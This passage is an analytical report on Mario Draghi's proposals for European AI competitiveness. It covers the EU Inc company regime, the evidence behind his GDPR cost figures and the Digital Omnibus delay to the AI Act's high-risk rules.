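He asked for more investment in computing and networks, and by September he could point to plans for at least five "gigafactories", data centres with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips each. He worried more about how Europe spends its money than about how many plans it has. The EU's 2023 semiconductor programme spread 8 billion euros of public money over 68 projects in 14 countries, or about 120 million euros a project. Japan put 12 billion dollars into a single company, Rapidus. He wanted Europe to copy the Japanese approach, and to have expert project managers rather than officials run high-risk, high-reward research programmes. Concentrating money avoids duplication, but one wrong choice can waste most of the budget, and Rapidus was not due to begin mass production until 2027.

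On energy, Draghi proposed that EU countries buy gas jointly, build more grid connections across borders, and put renewable and nuclear plants on long-term contracts so that the price of gas no longer sets what they earn. He conceded that new grids and power stations would not lower prices quickly. His changing forecasts show how hard it is to plan for demand. In February he expected European data centres' electricity use to more than triple by the end of the decade, but in September he expected it to rise by 70 per cent by 2030.

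His last remedy was public procurement, which amounts to 16 per cent of the EU's GDP. He argued that if governments reserved even a small share of it for European suppliers, companies offering European cloud services or industrial AI would have reliable customers. This would address the weak demand he had complained of in the Financial Times. It would also favour local products by law, which he wanted member states to stop doing against one another. He warned that without common rules, each government would buy from its own firms.

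### The 28th regime by the end of 2026

Of Draghi's proposed remedies, the 28th regime most directly addresses the link he drew between internal barriers and Europe's lag in AI. It is a set of EU-wide company rules that a firm could choose instead of any of the 27 national ones. In March 2025 he described it as a single body of company, insolvency, labour and tax law for innovative firms, and asked the Italian parliament to support it. By September he was calling for a "true" 28th regime and doubted that one would come soon. He said that member states' backing was uncertain and that the first step would probably be little more than a digital identity for businesses.

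The Commission published its proposal, known as EU Inc, on 18 March 2026, exactly a year after his statement in Rome. It would create a limited company that one or more people could found in any member state, or form by converting or merging existing firms (Inacio, 2026). The proposal included an insolvency chapter for innovative start-ups. According to Mailly (2026), the chapter brought back a simplified winding-up procedure that had been dropped from an earlier EU insolvency law. Such a procedure matters to founders and investors because most start-ups fail.

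National governments then cut the proposal down. Tech.eu's *EU Inc* (2026) reported that by mid-October the original campaigners for EU Inc were warning that the negotiations had gutted it. On 23 October the Council of the EU, where member states' ministers meet, adopted its negotiating position (*EU Inc*, Council of the EU, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc* (2026), the Council kept online registration within two days for at most 100 euros, but left out the central EU register and the whole insolvency chapter. It also kept a scheme for paying employees in stock options, but limited the tax provisions to companies with fewer than 750 employees and annual turnover of up to 150 million euros.

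This is somewhat more than the digital identity Draghi had predicted, but far less than the four bodies of common law he had described. Of those four, the Council's text covers company law and a small part of tax. Employees' say in running a company would generally depend on the law of the country where the company has its registered office. Esther Lynch, head of the European Trade Union Confederation, called this "a loophole factory for multinationals", because a company could register wherever workers' rights are weakest. A common labour law would close the loophole, but governments would first have to agree on one.

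Workers' rights also held up the proposal in the European Parliament, according to Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026). MEPs had tentatively scheduled a vote for 12 November. The European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026) for the session later that month highlights votes on the budget and on two simplification packages, but none on EU Inc. By then, start-up organisations, the bill's natural supporters, had called on the Commission to withdraw it at the Slush technology conference in Helsinki, as IO+'s *European startups reject watered-down EU-Inc proposal* (2026) reported on 21 November.

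Even a generous version of this legal form would fix only part of the problem Draghi described. An investor in Paris could more easily buy shares in a Tallinn company with a familiar legal form, but the company would still have to follow each country's rules on value-added tax and on many of the services it might sell.

### Dependence on the United States and China

In his later speeches, Draghi increasingly treated technology as a matter of power. In Rimini he said that the United States and China openly use their control of technology and strategic resources to win concessions on other matters, so a Europe too dependent on either could not be sovereign. No single European country could afford the necessary industry. American chip factories cost 30 to 65 billion dollars each, while European projects generally cost 2 to 3 billion. He concluded that only some form of common debt could pay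 for projects on the American scale.

Draghi's February 2026 speech in Leuven, *The Foundations of New Europe* (Draghi, 2026), discussed what leverage Europe has in return, though it did not mention AI. European firms control all production of extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technology for printing the most advanced chips, and he wanted Europe to deepen its position in such supply chains. In practice, ASML holds this monopoly, and it builds the machines' light sources in California, so the American government has a say in who may buy the machines. China also has leverage, since it supplies more than 90 per cent of the EU's rare earth imports. Draghi proposed that willing countries respond by moving towards a federation without waiting for the rest.

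In Aachen he returned to AI and argued that more was at stake. He cited scenarios from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in which AI accounts for about half of productivity growth over the next decade. Unlike electricity or the internet, he said, AI improves with use, so the economies that first combine data, computing and widespread adoption "will move ahead permanently". This claim is stronger than the evidence supports. Search engines also improved with use, and DeepSeek had shown a year earlier that a lead in AI can shrink quickly. But DeepSeek came from China, which by Draghi's account was mobilising on a scale similar to America's, while Europe was not.

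In December 2026, American companies still offered the strongest publicly available models. Chinese developers were some months behind but led in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A European manufacturer that wanted a model for the industrial AI Draghi had in mind could pay an American company to use the best one or download a slightly weaker one from China.

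## Which digital rules did he want changed, and does the evidence support him?

In early 2025 Draghi objected to the EU's digital rules in general but singled out only one law, the GDPR. In February he told the European Parliament that the EU had "prioritised precaution over innovation, especially in the digital sector". In March he told Italian legislators that there were 100 laws on high technology and 200 regulators across the member states. He denied wanting wholesale deregulation and asked for "only a little less confusion". His 2024 report had counted over 270 regulators in digital networks, according to Legal Dive. Such totals are a poor guide to the burden on a company, because even a uniform law needs an enforcer in each country, and ten kinds of regulator in each of 27 countries make 270.

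He did not mention the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, in the Financial Times article, the Parliament speech or the March hearing. But his 2024 report had already criticised unclear overlaps between the AI Act and the GDPR (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025).

### Where the GDPR figures come from

Draghi relied on three figures. In the Financial Times, he wrote that the cost of complying with the GDPR had cut the profits of small European technology firms by up to 12 per cent (quoted in Proto Thema). In February he said the law had made data 20 per cent more expensive for EU companies. He repeated both figures in a speech at the Politecnico di Milano on 1 December 2025, published as *Perchè l'Europa deve investire sull'AI* (Draghi, 2025), and added that the GDPR had reduced venture capital investment in European technology by about a quarter. He credited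 only unnamed "studies", but the figures match the work of three groups of economists.

The 12 per cent appears to come from a working paper, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022). The GDPR covers any company that targets people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether profits fell more after 2018 in industries that sold a larger share of their output to the EU, measuring that share separately for each country. Across 61 countries, they estimated an average fall in profits of 8 per cent. The fall was 4 percentage points larger for technology firms with fewer than 500 employees, which gives 12. Tech Monitor reported a fall of 4.6 per cent for large technology firms, but Chen and colleagues could not distinguish that effect from zero.

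Draghi called the small firms European, but EU companies made up only about 5 per cent of the sample with complete accounts. The published article, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), also reached a much milder result. It found no statistically significant effect on profits across all industries. For information and communications firms, it found a 2.1 per cent fall in profits and no effect on sales. Frey and Presidente counted only sales to consumers, because the GDPR protects people and not businesses. They left EU companies out of their main sample so that a European slump would not look like an effect of the law.

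The 2.1 per cent figure does not directly replace the 12 per cent figure, because it covers firms of all sizes and measures exposure to the EU differently. But the effect was no longer significant from 2019, which suggests that much of the cost was a one-off, and Frey and Presidente declined to call the relationship causal. They did find some evidence that smaller firms fared worse. Draghi was probably right about who bore the cost, but he used the largest available estimate after Frey and Presidente had published a more cautious one. By December he had also changed "up to 12 per cent" to "about 12 per cent".

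His figure for data is closer to its source. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American ones before and after the GDPR. The EU firms cut data storage by 26 per cent and processing by 15 per cent relative to the American firms. The economists estimated that data would have had to become 22 per cent more expensive to cause such cuts. Because they inferred this increase from firms' behaviour, a firm that deleted old customer records it had no use for would push the estimate up.

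Draghi did not mention that Demirer and colleagues also found that total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Dividing those increases by 22 per cent suggests that data accounted for roughly 0.5 to 3 per cent of the firms' costs. An AI developer may well spend a larger share of its budget on data. But the study measured the storage and processing of data in the cloud, while Draghi used the figure in September to support a complaint about collecting public web pages to train AI models.

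The venture capital figure fits the findings of *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021), which used two commercial databases to compare investment in EU ventures with investment in the United States and elsewhere. Its data ended almost a year after the law took effect, according to INFORMS, the journal's publisher. European deals became fewer and smaller relative to deals elsewhere, especially for companies that were new, worked with data or sold to consumers. Silicon Continent puts the fall in the number of deals at 26.1 per cent relative to the United States, so Draghi's "quarter" seems to refer to the number of deals, not the amount invested. A relative fall can also overstate Europe's loss, because an American fund that backs a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin lowers the European count and raises the American one.

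Later work by the same economists and a fourth colleague found a smaller effect for American investors. They used data on nearly 100,000 deals to estimate that these investors cut their EU investment by 13 per cent, according to ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) adds that the pullback eventually eased.

Even if the GDPR had cut European venture capital investment by a quarter throughout the past decade, it would explain little of the gap with the United States. Venture investment averaged 0.2 per cent of GDP in the EU over that period and 0.7 per cent in the United States, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. Without a cut of that size, the EU figure would have been only about 0.27 per cent.

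None of the three groups estimated the value of privacy, and Frey and Presidente say they take no position on whether the law made people better or worse off overall. A Silicon Continent writer who worries about the GDPR's costs also wrote that, as a consumer, he or she was relieved to know the rules apply. A review by Decarolis and Firullo concluded that the law had raised formal privacy standards at a significant and uneven economic cost.

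Some research has found that the GDPR did little commercial harm. Frey and Presidente cite a study of an online travel company that found no significant effect on revenue, and another of 1,500 firms that estimated that online revenue fell by 0.6 per cent. Chen and colleagues estimated that patent applications by technology firms rose by 30 per cent, although the patents they describe are for tools to comply with the GDPR, such as software for managing consent. In their VoxEU summary, *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*, they still favoured amending the law because it had put smaller companies at a disadvantage.

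### A pause for high-risk AI

Draghi became more specific in September 2025, when he called for a "radical simplification" of the GDPR, including the requirements that member states had added to it. The only changes proposed at the time would ease record-keeping and extend some exemptions for small firms to slightly larger ones. He also called the AI Act "another source of uncertainty".

The AI Act takes effect in stages. Draghi said the first rules, which included a ban on systems that pose an "unacceptable" risk, had caused no major complications. Most large developers had signed codes of practice, and Commission guidelines had clarified who was responsible for what. He wanted the EU to pause the next stage, which covers high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and health, "until we better understand the drawbacks". More broadly, he wanted regulators to base enforcement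 on after-the-fact assessments of models' real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks.

Companies discover a rule's drawbacks by complying with it, so a pause alone would not reveal them. The EU would have learned more from a trial in one or two industries. Draghi's enforcement proposal also fits the high-risk stage poorly, because he spoke of judging models, while this part of the AI Act regulates systems according to their use. A simple program that helps an employer reject job applicants can count as high-risk even if its underlying model is weak.

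### The argument against precaution

Draghi explained the reasoning behind these demands in his Milan speech, starting with growth. If EU productivity kept growing at its average rate of the past decade, he said, the ageing population would leave the economy no larger in 25 years than it was in 2025. AI could raise productivity growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year if it spread as digital technology did in America in the late 1990s, and by about 1.3 points if it spread as electricity did in the 1920s. He expected AI to spread faster than earlier technologies, so countries that hesitated would soon fall behind.

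He then turned to the precautionary principle, the idea that it is safer to slow or limit a technology's use when its risks are uncertain. He accepted it for clearly bounded fields, such as parts of environmental protection. He thought it inadequate for general-purpose technologies like AI, because the range of possible outcomes is much wider and regulators have to weigh risks against benefits before they know the facts. But this uncertainty should also reduce confidence in the benefits. Whether it is better to act early or wait depends largely on whether people can undo the damage if they guess wrong, which Draghi did not discuss.

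Draghi also argued that Europe had treated early, provisional judgements as settled doctrine and put them into laws that are extremely hard to change. In 2016 the GDPR gave privacy a great deal of weight compared with innovation, and that balance still bound Europe in 2025. He compared this to ancestors who restricted electricity after the first shock instead of designing safe installations. The comparison is unfair to the GDPR, which sets conditions for using personal data and so resembles a wiring code more than a ban. He had a better case on rigidity, but slow lawmaking is also a reason to act early. If the EU waits until people have been hurt, it may take years to write the rule that was needed.

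Draghi concluded that Europe should lower the burden of proof for new technologies, give AI's potential the same weight as its risks, and change rules quickly when technology makes them obsolete. He also said that letting new technologies spread without control, as happened with social media, was "not a responsible alternative". Equal weight is a sensible correction if regulators have been ignoring the benefits. But it does not decide particular cases, because a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a likely but modest gain.

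He named job losses, greater inequality, fraud and privacy violations as the risks of AI. He thought mass unemployment unlikely and said government policy would help decide how widely people shared the gains. He also argued that AI could reduce some inequalities, citing an American study in which it cut emergency-room waiting times by more than 55 per cent, and another in which students with AI tutors rose from the 35th to the 60th percentile. He listed no severe or irreversible harm, such as an attack that disables a power grid, although in September he had named critical infrastructure as one of the fields the paused rules would cover.

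### Objections from privacy groups and defenders of the AI Act

According to a policy brief by Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, EU digital laws restrict companies in advance to prevent harm that may be irreversible, whereas American regulators tend to step in only after there is evidence of harm. Draghi's argument leaves out this reason for acting early. Assessing software after its release can work when a bank's system wrongly refuses someone a loan, because the bank can reconsider and pay compensation, but it cannot undo a death caused by a failed diagnostic system.

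In Draghi's defence, a delay to the AI Act does not leave products such as medical devices, lifts and toys unregulated, because they have their own safety laws. Patients also lose out if a good diagnostic system reaches hospitals a year late. These arguments support treating some high-risk uses more leniently than others, which is a different policy from pausing the whole stage.

Funcas, a Spanish research foundation, concedes that the AI Act will cost firms money and delay some products, but calls the costs "a strategic down payment". It argues that a market that people trust and that respects their rights would in time make Europe less dependent on American technology, provided the EU also reforms its capital markets. Draghi could answer that the costs come first and nobody has measured the later benefit.

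In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, technology specialist Robin Berjon agrees with Draghi that Europe's rules have become too complex. But he thinks Europe needs good regulation to be competitive, since companies invest where rules are clear and enforcement is predictable. A pause with no end date would have added to the uncertainty Draghi complained of.

Privacy campaigners reject any trade-off between rights and growth. In September 2026 noyb, an Austrian digital rights group, attacked a leaked Irish proposal on AI and personal data. Ireland was then chairing the Council of the EU, and noyb's *KI* called the proposal a "digital expropriation" of Europeans that put AI companies' profits before fundamental rights. Draghi, by contrast, treated privacy as one interest to balance against others.

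His argument also overlooks a practical use of data rights. A European Trade Union Institute study, reported by Turki (2026) in *Digitaler Omnibus*, concluded that the EU's planned changes would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, had used GDPR requests for their own data to defend their rights as workers. If enforcement depends on demonstrated harm, as Draghi wanted, people need a way to show that they have been harmed.

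### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, two months after Draghi asked for a pause. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a package of amendments to the GDPR, cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act, meant to save businesses 5 billion euros by 2029.

On 1 December Draghi told his audience in Milan that the Commission had "already postponed" some of the strictest provisions on high-risk AI. The Commission had only proposed a delay, 12 days earlier, and it cannot change a law without the European Parliament and the Council. In May 2026 Parliament announced a provisional deal, which it said both institutions still had to adopt before 2 August, when the high-risk rules were due to apply. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reprints the announcement.

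The Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The new law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Council's statement, carried in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
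| Systems built into products | 2 August 2028 |

From December 2026, the law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The law firm DLA Piper stressed that the law does not suspend the AI Act, whose risk-based structure remains in place.

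Draghi got a delay with fixed dates, not the open-ended pause he had asked for. The EU passed it in only about eight months, so its digital laws can be easier to change than he said, at least when the main change is to a timetable.

It is doubtful how much credit Draghi deserves for the delay. The Council's statement traces the wider simplification drive to October 2024, when EU leaders called for action on the reports by Draghi and by Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister. *Why GDPR Reform Isn't Enough*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, says that Draghi's report prompted much of the push for reform, but argues that changing digital laws will achieve little without opening up services markets. Both refer to his 2024 report, not his September 2025 call for a pause. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* instead attributes the delay to companies needing technical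 standards and guidelines before they could comply.

Draghi has had less success with the GDPR. In Milan he welcomed the Commission's plan for a more flexible definition of personal data for training AI models. The Council rejected that change when it agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council's position would keep the existing definition but make it simpler to use data for AI training. Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business federation, called the compromise a step in completely the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, while Rudl (2026) wrote in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that it would often make data easier to use at the expense of privacy. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.
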